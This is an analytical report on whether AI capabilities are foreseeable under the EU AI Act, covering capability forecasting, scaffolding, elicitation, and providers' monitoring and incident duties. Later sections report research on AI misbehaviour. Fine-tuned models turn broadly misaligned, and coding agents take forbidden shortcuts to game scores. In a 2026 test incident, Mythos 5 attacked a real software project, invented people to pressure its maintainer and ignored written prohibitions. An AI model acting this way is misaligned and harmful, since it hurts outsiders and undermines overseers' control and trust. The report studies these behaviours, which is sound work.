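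Hints can also make testing cheaper. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked very similar models about as accurately with one hinted attempt per problem as with five ordinary attempts. If this result carried over to safety tests, it would weaken the argument that a thorough search costs too much. One British cybersecurity test costs roughly $3,000 to $5,000 per attempt with a leading model.

### Luck and the limits of small experiments

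For the Delphi forecasts, the researchers averaged three training runs, each started from different random numbers, at every budget below the largest. With a single run at most budgets, the teacher method's average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

Lourie and colleagues found a related problem with predicting the loss itself. They fitted a scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million, about eight times the largest in the fit. The result depended on how carefully they chose training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. When they tried 4 combinations of settings per model size, they saw no scaling law, and with 16 they could not estimate one reliably. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and only with 256 was it accurate. Smaller models were more sensitive to these settings. At 4 million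 parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

Small experiments take little compute, since a model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one graphics chip. But small errors grow when researchers extrapolate, and Lourie and colleagues recommend using small experiments to understand how a design behaves as well as to predict its loss. The predicted loss also does not show which tasks a model will be able to do.

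They rely on an earlier finding that models with the same loss have the same capabilities, provided they learned from the same data. If this finding holds, it could help with regression testing. A developer that replaces a model with another of equal loss, trained on the same data, could expect few new abilities before any further training. The developer could not use the finding to learn what either model can do.

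Chance may also determine whether a model acquires an ability at all. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) covers models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts for each size. Some abilities appeared abruptly and at random times during training, when the model learned which earlier words to pay attention to. The paper also cites a finding by Zhao and colleagues that on many tasks, models of the same size either succeed reliably or fail completely depending on the random start, with larger models succeeding more often.

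Average scores can hide large differences between models of the same size. Suppose a model that has an ability scores 90% and one without it scores zero. If 10% of small models, 30% of medium ones and 60% of large ones acquire it, the average scores are 9%, 27% and 54%. The averages rise smoothly, even though every individual model scores either 90% or zero. Even a perfect forecast would therefore give a company training one large model only the probability that it will acquire the ability. These experiments used small models, and it isn't clear how much the results for the largest ones still depend on chance. Van Adrichem and colleagues could not check, because they had only one run at the largest size.

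*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how models work internally, warns that tests of an unfinished model offer limited assurance about the final one, because an ability can appear after a small increase in scale or training time. It adds that the internal mechanisms may develop gradually even when the behaviour changes suddenly. In principle, then, researchers could foresee an ability by examining the model's internals. In a very small example, Hong and Hong trained a model with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare and found a sudden change in the words it produced that did not show in the loss curve. The model is so small that the result is little more than an illustration, and they too had to decide beforehand what to measure.

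### Forecasting capability in general

A forecaster can avoid many of these difficulties by predicting overall capability instead of performance on a single task. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. The best score among models without this kind of reasoning had risen by 6 points a year.

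Epoch AI also publishes a range within which the next record-setting model should fall nine times out of ten. The line runs through records up to June 2026. For 12 November 2026 it gives 168.0, with a range from 164.5 to 174.1. Three days before that date, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. The previous record was 169. Bogaart and colleagues note that the new score is above the trend but also call it "just one data point", and it lies at the very edge of the range rather than clearly outside. (Epoch AI had changed its scoring method in the meantime, which moved the scores of stronger models by about one point on average.)

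At 14 points a year, six points correspond to about five months of progress, so a provider that had relied on the trend would have expected a model this capable in the spring of 2027. That forecast is useful for planning a review and far better than most forecasts for single tasks.

Extrapolation works only as long as the trend lasts. Extending the trend line for models without reasoning to June 2026 would have given a score of just under 144. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month, a level the line would not have reached until 2029. Even afterwards, it is hard to tell when the pace changed. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the acceleration at about 90% and dated it to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out.

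The single line may also combine several trends. In a November 2026 comment on the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist writes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If that is right, a provider would do better to follow the record of the developer whose model it licenses than that of the whole industry.

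Forecasters also have to translate an overall score into something a product might do. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that shows the expected score at each level of the index. Where the curve is steep, a few points on the index make a large difference to the expected score. If a hypothetical test had an expected score of 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − 168)/2)), where x is the index, the expected score would be 50% at the trend value for November 2026, which is 168. It would be 15% at the bottom of Epoch AI's range and 95% at the top. A forecast of general capability that is accurate to within a few months can therefore leave the result on a single test almost completely uncertain.

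Models also improve unevenly. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave it scores of 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. Benchmarks still differ from ordinary work. Epoch AI's Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

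### Existence and timing

A developer with a series of smaller models can now reasonably estimate whether a larger one will have a particular ability, as long as someone has named the ability and written a test for it. This makes it harder to argue that an ability was unforeseeable merely because smaller models scored zero. Article 9 does not necessarily require such forecasts, however. The hint method dates from November 2026, and under the draft standard on AI risk management, the state of the art need not include research that is still experimental.

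None of these methods produces the list of abilities to test. Someone who wants to know whether a future model will infer illness from CVs can write a test and forecast the result, but they must first think of illness as something the model might infer. They would not learn of that possibility from a falling loss or a rising index. The research therefore supports a claim that an ability was unforeseeable mainly where nobody had a good reason to think of it. Whether anyone had such a reason depends as much on the product and the people it affects as on machine learning.

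Most providers of high-risk systems could not use these methods. The hiring company licenses its model and has no series of smaller ones to study. It can more simply look at what larger models can already do. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 Nano scored 146.3 in March 2026, close to the 147.1 that its leading model o3 had scored eleven months earlier. Similar scores do not guarantee the same abilities, but a company that builds on small, cheap models can expect its product to gain many of the abilities that researchers report in the largest ones, perhaps within a year or so. Such reports are also the kind of data that the EU court asked for in the antibiotics cases.

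Predicted dates are much less reliable. The provider in the earlier example expected an ability in three or four years, but it appeared after eight months. Anyone who followed the old trend in the index would have been wrong by almost as much, so the mistake alone hardly proves carelessness. But the change of pace in 2024 is now well known. A provider in 2028 should not postpone a test only because it forecasts the ability for 2031, particularly if it could easily run the test on each new version of the model.

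## Capabilities that fine-tuning, tools and scaffolding add

Forecasts about larger models matter to the hiring company mainly when it changes supplier or version, because it licenses its model rather than training one from scratch. But the company decides what to build around the model, and its customers can add more. A search tool, more time to work on each job application, or further training on past recruitment decisions can give the program abilities that the model alone did not show in the developer's tests.

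In one respect these gains are easier to foresee than gains from scale, because anyone with access to a finished model can attach a tool and test the result, while nobody can test a larger model before it exists. A provider that missed such an ability has to explain why it did not try the combination, and the strength of that explanation depends largely on how well known the effect was.

### Gains expressed as training compute

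It is hard to compare the value of a web browser with the value of a better prompt, because they help with different tasks. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. They asked how much more training compute a model would have needed to improve by the same amount, and called the answer the "compute-equivalent gain". The calculation has four steps:

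1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the performance again.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to perform equally well.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One of their examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its makers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20. The fine-tuning took only about 0.1% of the compute that had gone into the original training. Some of their other estimates were:

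| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A web browser (WebGPT) | Over 13 on a question-answering test | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| A prompt to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
| An agent that plans and learns from its mistakes (LATS) | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times higher |
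| A checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Training on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single figure. A gain on one test also does not make a model better in general. Training models to follow instructions, for example, improved results on tests of following instructions as much as increasing training compute by a factor of over 3,900 would, but did not improve results on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues did not know how far the gains add up when developers combine techniques, or how the gains change as models grow.

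Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. These figures are dated, but fine-tuning is still much cheaper than training. Many more people can therefore extend a model, "potentially in unanticipated ways", than can build one. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models, later put the gains from extending models in a similar range. Its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* compares them to multiplying the training compute by between five and twenty.

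### Tools and scaffolding

More recent measurements usually keep the model fixed and change the scaffold. Many use SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on fixing real software bugs. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, compares publicly available scaffolds on it, and *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects results from developers and independent monitors. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 forecast of agent capabilities that separated weak from strong elicitation. A smaller experiment in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) uses τ-bench, where the model acts as a shop's customer service agent.

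| Test | Model | What changed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Scaffold, from SWE-agent to PatchPilot | From 33.6% to 53.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Elicitation, from low to high | From 33% to 62.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grok 4 | Scaffold, from SWE-agent to the developer's own | 14 to 16 points higher |
| τ-bench, 15 retail tasks | GPT-4o | One setting that selects the scaffold | Up to 27 points apart |

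The last figure, a 27-point spread, is weaker evidence than it looks because it represents only four of 15 tasks, and repeating a single trial can change the score by two tasks by chance. The survey also found a narrower spread for newer models, from 73.2% to 77.6%, but it mixed results for Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, so differences between the models may explain part of that spread.

More elaborate scaffolds are not reliably better. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* lists one case in which the success rate rose from 80% to 100% after the developers cut the number of tools from 15 to 2. The survey likewise found that a minimal scaffold with a few well-chosen functions can perform almost as well as a full-featured one. A provider therefore cannot work out how much a scaffold improves a model by counting the scaffold's features.

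The company can't rely on the total score either. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that a new scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without improving its overall result. Suppose the hiring program passes 60 of 100 internal tests both before and after the company gives it a new scaffold, but ten of the 60 are different. If one of those ten involves working out who an anonymous applicant is, the program has a new and possibly harmful ability that the total does not show. The paper also measured how closely rankings of the same models agreed across scaffolds, with higher values meaning closer agreement. The value was 0.15 on a test of using websites and 0.85 on a test of reproducing research, so experience with one kind of task is a poor guide to another.

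Even so, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* calls it "conventional wisdom" by 2026 that the choice of scaffold makes a meaningful difference. A company that sells an agent in 2028 could hardly argue that it did not expect a scaffold to make the model more capable. It could argue only that it did not expect the particular ability or so large a gain.

Tools can also give a model new information or let it act on the outside world, which has little to do with its skill. A model without internet access can't find an applicant's social media posts, however cleverly a tester prompts it. The provider doesn't need a benchmark to predict that a search tool would make this possible. For such tools, the provider can start by listing what the tool makes available and asking whom that could harm.

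### More computation on each task

A model can also do more if it works for longer. Testers limit its work by setting a budget of tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write. UK AISI points out that a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, so a model may fail because it ran out of tokens rather than because it lacked the ability. A human expert would need about 20 hours to break into AISI's simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", and no model completed the task with a budget below 30 million tokens.

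The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that, in the institute's tests, models solved about 8% of the cybersecurity tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, and some tasks took 50 million. On software engineering tests, success rates rose by about 25% when the token budget increased from one million to ten million. A larger budget also improved results on the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam by about 22%.

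The institute's researchers looked for the point at which extra computation stops helping. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, they ran seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks, one with 32 steps and one with 7. Performance rose "log-linearly" with computation and they observed no plateau. This means that each tenfold increase in the budget adds about the same amount:

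steps completed = a + b × log₁₀(budget)

If b were 4, for example, going from one million tokens to ten million would add four steps, and going from ten million to a hundred million would add another four. Each additional four steps takes ten times as many tokens as the previous four.

If there is no known maximum budget, a provider has to choose one for testing, and the sensible starting point is what users could plausibly spend. The hiring company decides how long the program works on each CV, so it can set a limit and test up to it. The developer of a model that anyone can download has no such control, and for dangerous abilities it has to consider determined attackers with large budgets.

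Developers who test for cyber risks should know by now that larger token budgets reveal greater ability. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, says evaluators need large token budgets to understand recent models. The institute also applied the analysis to tasks from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI agents, and found that higher budgets reveal faster progress as well as greater ability. A provider that extrapolates from tests with a small, fixed budget may therefore expect an ability to emerge later than it does.

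### Repeated attempts

A model that usually fails at a task may still succeed if someone keeps trying. Suppose a tester runs a task 100 times and the model never succeeds. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^100. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 2.95%

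A true rate of nearly 3% is therefore still compatible with a hundred failures. If the rate is 3% and a user then makes 100 attempts of her own, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 95%

The figure 95% appears twice because both uses come from the same calculation. The bound is the success rate at which 100 attempts have a 5% chance of all failing, so at that rate another 100 attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success.

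| Failed trials in the test | Highest rate the test leaves open | Chance of a success in 100 attempts at that rate | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% | 26% |

To be 95% confident that a user with 100 attempts has at most a 5% chance of success, the tester would need about 5,840 failures in a row. At $3,000 per attempt, the lower end of the cost of the British cybersecurity test mentioned earlier, that would come to more than $17 million. Few would call it unreasonable to stop sooner. The provider simply can't describe a hundred failures as proof that the model lacks the ability. (They don't prove that it has the ability either. The true rate may be zero.)

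The arithmetic assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. If a model averages 3% because it always solves 3% of tasks and never solves the rest, repeating an unsolved task a hundred times won't help. The arithmetic also assumes that an attacker can keep trying after a failure, but one who sets off an alarm on the first attempt may not get a second.

Repeated attempts are useful only if someone can also recognise a success, so their value depends on the checker as much as on the model. Success is easy to recognise when a program runs or a password opens an account, but harder with a chemical recipe. Suppose 100 attempts produce three correct answers and 97 wrong ones, and a checker accepts every correct answer. If it also accepts 1% of the wrong ones, about three in four of the accepted answers are correct. If it accepts 10% of the wrong ones, fewer than one in four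 are.

If the hiring program processes 50,000 ill applicants and wrongly marks down one in a hundred, it harms about 500 people, whether or not anyone notices. A test on 100 ill applicants would miss the problem more than a third of the time.

Developers have little excuse for overlooking the gains from repeated attempts. UK AISI lists generating many answers and choosing the best as a standard elicitation technique, and a provider with a decent estimate of the success rate can even calculate the size of the gain using elementary statistics.

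### When a test understates a model

Testers call it "under-elicitation" when a test shows less than a model can do. The sampling bound accounts only for bad luck with the prompt, tools and budget that the tester used, so the success rate could be higher with others. A thousand failures at "The Last Ones" with a budget of ten million tokens would have put the success rate below 0.3%, but only for that budget.

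A model that scores zero on a task may still be able to do part of it, as the hint experiments by van Adrichem and colleagues showed. If a tool or a knowledgeable user supplies the missing part, the model may produce a result that it could not alone.

*Best Practice*, official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that a model may have capabilities that it does not display under default settings, and that the number of attempts and the reasoning effort affect the results. The network is a group of governments that includes the European Union, the United States and Japan. The guidance also warns that testers overstate a model's capabilities if they tune their prompts on the same questions they later report results on. It suggests exploring with two to five questions, tuning on 70–80% of the set and keeping the rest for the final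 test.

This document doesn't bind providers of high-risk systems; it is written for outside evaluators and covers agents only in part. But it is good evidence of common knowledge, and because the EU helped write it, a provider would struggle to persuade a European authority that one run with default settings was state of the art. (The Code of Practice sets a separate elicitation standard for the most capable general-purpose models.) The guidance is less helpful for deciding when a small company has done enough, because it doesn't specify which steps evaluators with few resources should prioritize.

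Published results may be out of date. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites an audit by Gringras and Salahshoor of 4,766 papers that evaluate language models. The median paper tested a model that was 10.85 points behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the time of the evaluation, or about nine months of progress at the recent pace. If a paper reports that models can't do something, a provider should check which models the researchers used and how they used them.

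A provider might quote an official text in its defence. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says that users can modify capabilities "in unforeseeable ways". But the same sentence lists those ways as prompts, fine-tuning and access to software tools, so testers knew the kinds of change and could not foresee only their results. The text also lists occasions for retesting a model, including new tools, fine-tuning for a specific field, and a third party's release of a new agent framework. A provider can follow such a list without predicting the outcome of each change.

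Davidson and colleagues propose a "safety buffer" to allow for gains that nobody can measure yet. Developers would take protective measures at a lower level of capability than the one considered dangerous. If later enhancements might improve a model as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, a developer could apply the precautions for a dangerous model to one trained with a tenth of the compute. The right size of the buffer is uncertain, and too large a buffer would subject many harmless models to burdensome precautions. For a provider under Article 9, the idea fits best where the harm would be severe and the precaution would impose little burden.

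### Fine-tuning and broad misalignment

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. It can teach a new skill or, as Snell and colleagues found, bring out an ability that would otherwise appear only in larger models. It can also change what a model tends to do with skills it already has. New abilities and changed tendencies are separate problems for a provider, because capability tests measure the best a model can do when pushed, while tendency tests measure how often it does something in ordinary use.

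The best-known example of fine-tuning changing a model's tendencies surprised even specialists. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security hole. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But when asked harmless questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it also sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave illegal advice or praised Nazi ideology.

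They named this "emergent misalignment", where misalignment means behaviour that goes against the developers' intentions. To measure it, they asked eight open questions many times, had another model score the answers for harm, and discarded incoherent ones. Later researchers repeated the experiment with other models and data. Their tests differ somewhat, so the rates are only roughly comparable.

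| Model | Training data | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 0% | About 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | Not given | About 50% |
| Weaker models, such as GPT-4o-mini | Insecure code | Not given | Almost none |
| Open models of various sizes | Bad medical, financial or sports advice | Not given | Up to 40% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Risky financial advice | 0% | 40.7% |

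The Llama result comes from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). Betley and colleagues also ran controls, in which training on secure code did not have the effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. They therefore suspect that the model picked up the apparent intent behind the answers, which in the original data was to harm an unsuspecting user.

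GPT-4o could already write hateful sentences, and fine-tuning made it do so more readily. The fine-tuned models still refused most openly harmful requests, so a provider that checked only for refusals would have found little wrong.

Fine-tuning sometimes makes a model less competent, and it may then give dangerous advice for that reason alone. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces a benchmark meant to distinguish this loss of competence from misalignment. It compares each fine-tuned model with its original version and with one trained on similar but harmless data, across eight models and thirteen training sets. The distinction does not matter to the person who gets the advice, but it helps the provider decide whether to look for better data or a gentler training method.

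The set-up around a model may affect its tendencies much less than its skills. *BAITBENCH* (2026) measured how often coding agents take a forbidden shortcut to get a better score. When the models were moved to a different scaffold, GPT-5.4's rate rose from 50.9% to 58.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 71.1% to 67.0%, but neither change was statistically significant. These results cover one kind of cheating in one set of tasks, so they do not show that scaffolds never affect a model's tendencies.

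### Predicting and preventing it

The leading explanation is that a few internal features of a model drive many kinds of bad behaviour at once. Wang and colleagues, whose work Betley and colleagues summarise, found a feature that resembles a "toxic persona". Training on insecure code strengthens this feature, which then becomes active in conversations about other subjects. If this is right, researchers should be able to predict such behaviour from the model's internals, and to some extent they can. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training to predict its alignment scores afterwards. The method needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually lacks.

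Several methods of prevention work in part:

- **Stopping early.** In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models had learned on average 93% of the task before any misalignment appeared. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would help, because in their experiments the coding skill went on improving after the misalignment had begun. Both can be true if the developer is willing to give up the last few per cent.
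- **Blocking the features.** *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reduced the effect by up to 95% without loss of quality by stopping the training from strengthening certain features. With prolonged training the misalignment came back, apparently through other features.
- **Correcting the model while it runs.** Pushing the Llama model's internal activity towards honesty cut its misaligned answers from 40.7% to about 21% at best.
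- **Adding good examples.** Wang and colleagues found that at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure to cause the effect, and that a small amount of harmless training afterwards reduced it.

The last remedy can leave misalignment that standard tests miss. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. It passed the standard test almost perfectly, but when an added instruction made the conversation look like a programming session, it again gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions. A provider should therefore test a fine-tuned model both with general questions and with inputs in the format of its training data, which for the hiring program means CVs.

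A provider also cannot always find the problem by reading the data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers and another model was trained on them. The second model could become misaligned too, even though the researchers had removed every sequence containing a number with negative associations, such as 666. This is a concern for companies that use one model to generate training data for another.

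Whether this result was foreseeable depends partly on when a provider fine-tuned its model. A provider that got it in 2024 could argue strongly that nobody could have expected it. By January 2026 *Nature* had published the finding, and by November researchers had built a standard benchmark for it. A company that fine-tunes a model in 2028 ought to know that narrow training can change unrelated behaviour.

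The hiring company would still not know whether its own data will have that effect. Most of the experiments used artificial data in which nearly every answer was bad. Wang and colleagues did produce the effect with bad career advice, which is fairly close to recruitment, but that data still differs from several thousand real hiring decisions, only some of them unfair. The evidence supports a duty to run a modest set of broad tests after fine-tuning, but not the claim that the company should have expected a particular change.

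### The July 2026 test incident

A test by UK AISI in July 2026 combined several of these routes. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, it gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge in which they had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents had open internet access, and the developers' misuse filters were off, so that the test would show the most the models could do.

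In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm.

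The OpenAI model misbehaved in one of 35 runs. If that was its true rate, a tester who stopped after ten runs would have had about a 75% chance of seeing no misbehaviour.

UK AISI traced the behaviour partly to its own choices. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could not solve the task within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The institute had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

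This episode could support either side of an argument about foreseeability. Expert testers wrote that the behaviour occurred "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate", which supports the claim that an ordinary company could not have anticipated it either. But the institute attributes the behaviour to an old decision that nobody reviewed, rather than to an ability nobody could have imagined, and the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out that kind of review.

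In October 2026 the institute published a closer investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet connection and edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to make it increasingly clear that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample they observed, even with 16 such edits, although it usually answered correctly when they asked whether an attack would do real harm. When they also added a section that told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A provider therefore can't assume that an agent will act in line with its answers to questions, or that it will always obey a written prohibition.

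They then tried eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios and counted how often each attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Developer | Model | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
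| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The zeros have different implications because the models' stated reasons for stopping differed. Opus 5.5's were mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5's were mostly practical obstacles, such as difficulty in carrying the attack out. A better tool might remove those obstacles, so the same model with the same tendencies could produce a different result. Järviniemi and colleagues make a similar point about Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. They also caution that the newer Claude models may have done better partly because they more often recognised the scenarios as tests of their conduct.

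All of this evidence comes from cybersecurity challenges, in configurations the developers do not sell to the public. Nobody has measured how often an agent in an ordinary business product would do anything comparable, and the institute knew of no clear case outside testing. Still, this kind of behaviour is now on public record. Suppose the hiring company gives its program open internet access in 2028 and tells it to check whether applicants' references are genuine. The company need not predict a particular deception to see that a persistent agent might contact people under a false name when direct enquiries fail. It can restrict the sites and accounts the agent may use, watch its actions as they happen, and require a person to approve each message.

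## What providers must do once a system is on the market

A provider that could not have foreseen an ability before release must still deal with it once someone notices it. The Act's rules for this start with routine data collection and end with orders from the authorities, and hardly any of them depend on what the provider could have foreseen. The table follows the European Commission's *Article 72*, *Article 20*, *Article 73*, *Article 79* and *Article 82* pages.

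| Provision | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Article 72 | The system is on the market | The provider collects and analyses data about it throughout its life |
| Article 9(2)(c) | The data point to a risk the provider had missed | The provider evaluates the risk |
| Article 20(1) | The provider has reason to think the system breaches the Act | The provider immediately corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls it |
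| Article 20(2) | The provider becomes aware that the system presents a risk | The provider immediately investigates the causes and informs the authority |
| Article 73 | A serious incident occurs | The provider reports it within 15 days or sooner, and investigates |
| Article 79 | An authority has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk | The authority checks whether the system complies and, if not, orders corrective action |
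| Article 82 | A high-risk system complies but still presents a risk | The authority orders measures to remove the risk |

The starting dates differ. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the sections of the Act that contain Articles 9 and 20, but not the chapter on monitoring and incidents, so artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page dates the reporting duty from 2 August 2026. But Articles 72 and 73 cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems were also postponed. The hiring company therefore probably has no monitoring or reporting duties before 2 December 2027. Article 79 covers all AI systems, so authorities can already use it to enforce the rules in force, such as the Act's bans.

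### Finding the problem and correcting it

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance "actively and systematically", so waiting for complaints is not enough. The Act defines performance as the ability to achieve the intended purpose, which for the hiring program means ranking applicants well. The data must also allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still meets all the high-risk requirements, including those in Article 9, so the company needs data on harm to applicants too. If it measured only how well the program ranks applicants, it could go for years without noticing that the model infers illness. Where relevant, it must also analyse how the program interacts with other AI systems, such as a customer's agent that adds social media posts to CVs.

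The Act requires providers to monitor their systems in proportion to the technology and its risks, and to describe this monitoring in a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan. The 2026 amendments replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, because the European Parliament and Council wanted to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisation. But without a binding template, a provider can more easily write a plan that covers only the problems the provider already expects.

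If the data show that a system breaches the Act, Article 20 requires the provider to act immediately. Separately, if they show a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate and inform the authority, but the article's wording does not require it to fix the problem.

Suppose nobody could have foreseen that the hiring model would infer illness. The company complied with Article 9 at launch, so when the customer's report arrives, the company has a risk to investigate but no breach to correct yet. Because the risk is now known, Article 9 requires the company to address it. If the company leaves the program as it is, the program stops complying and the company must correct it.

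The result is less certain when an employer uses the program to decide whom to dismiss. If the narrow reading of Article 9 is right, the provider commits no breach by leaving this risk of misuse in place, so it has no duty to correct the system. It must still inform the authority, which can order it to act.

### Reporting serious incidents

A "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The hiring case probably fits the last category. EU law prohibits employers from discriminating on grounds of disability, and the Court of Justice has held that a long-term illness can count as a disability.

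The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest dates run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

- 15 days in ordinary cases
- 10 days if someone has died
- 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement"

An infringement can count as widespread if it harms the collective interests of people in at least two member states other than the one where it originated or where the company responsible is based. If a German company's program marks down ill applicants in France and Spain, the company may therefore have two days to report this instead of fifteen. It can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

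After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the causes. This is difficult for a company that rents its model from another developer. If the developer replaces the model during the investigation, it may be impossible to reproduce the incident.

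Article 73 requires makers of medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights. If a user of the insulin app ended up in hospital, its maker would report that under medical device law instead.

The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on incident reporting by 2 August 2025. It published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September, according to its announcement, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The consultation on the draft closed on 7 November, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). The first aim listed in the Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is an early warning system that lets authorities identify "potentially harmful patterns".

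The definition of a serious incident limits how early the warning can come, because the harm or breach must already have happened. If the company's own testers discover the inference before it affects anyone, they have found a risk but not an incident. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* also criticises the Act for being vague about when an incident is serious. It is unclear, for example, whether one unfairly rejected applicant is enough.

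### Orders from the authorities

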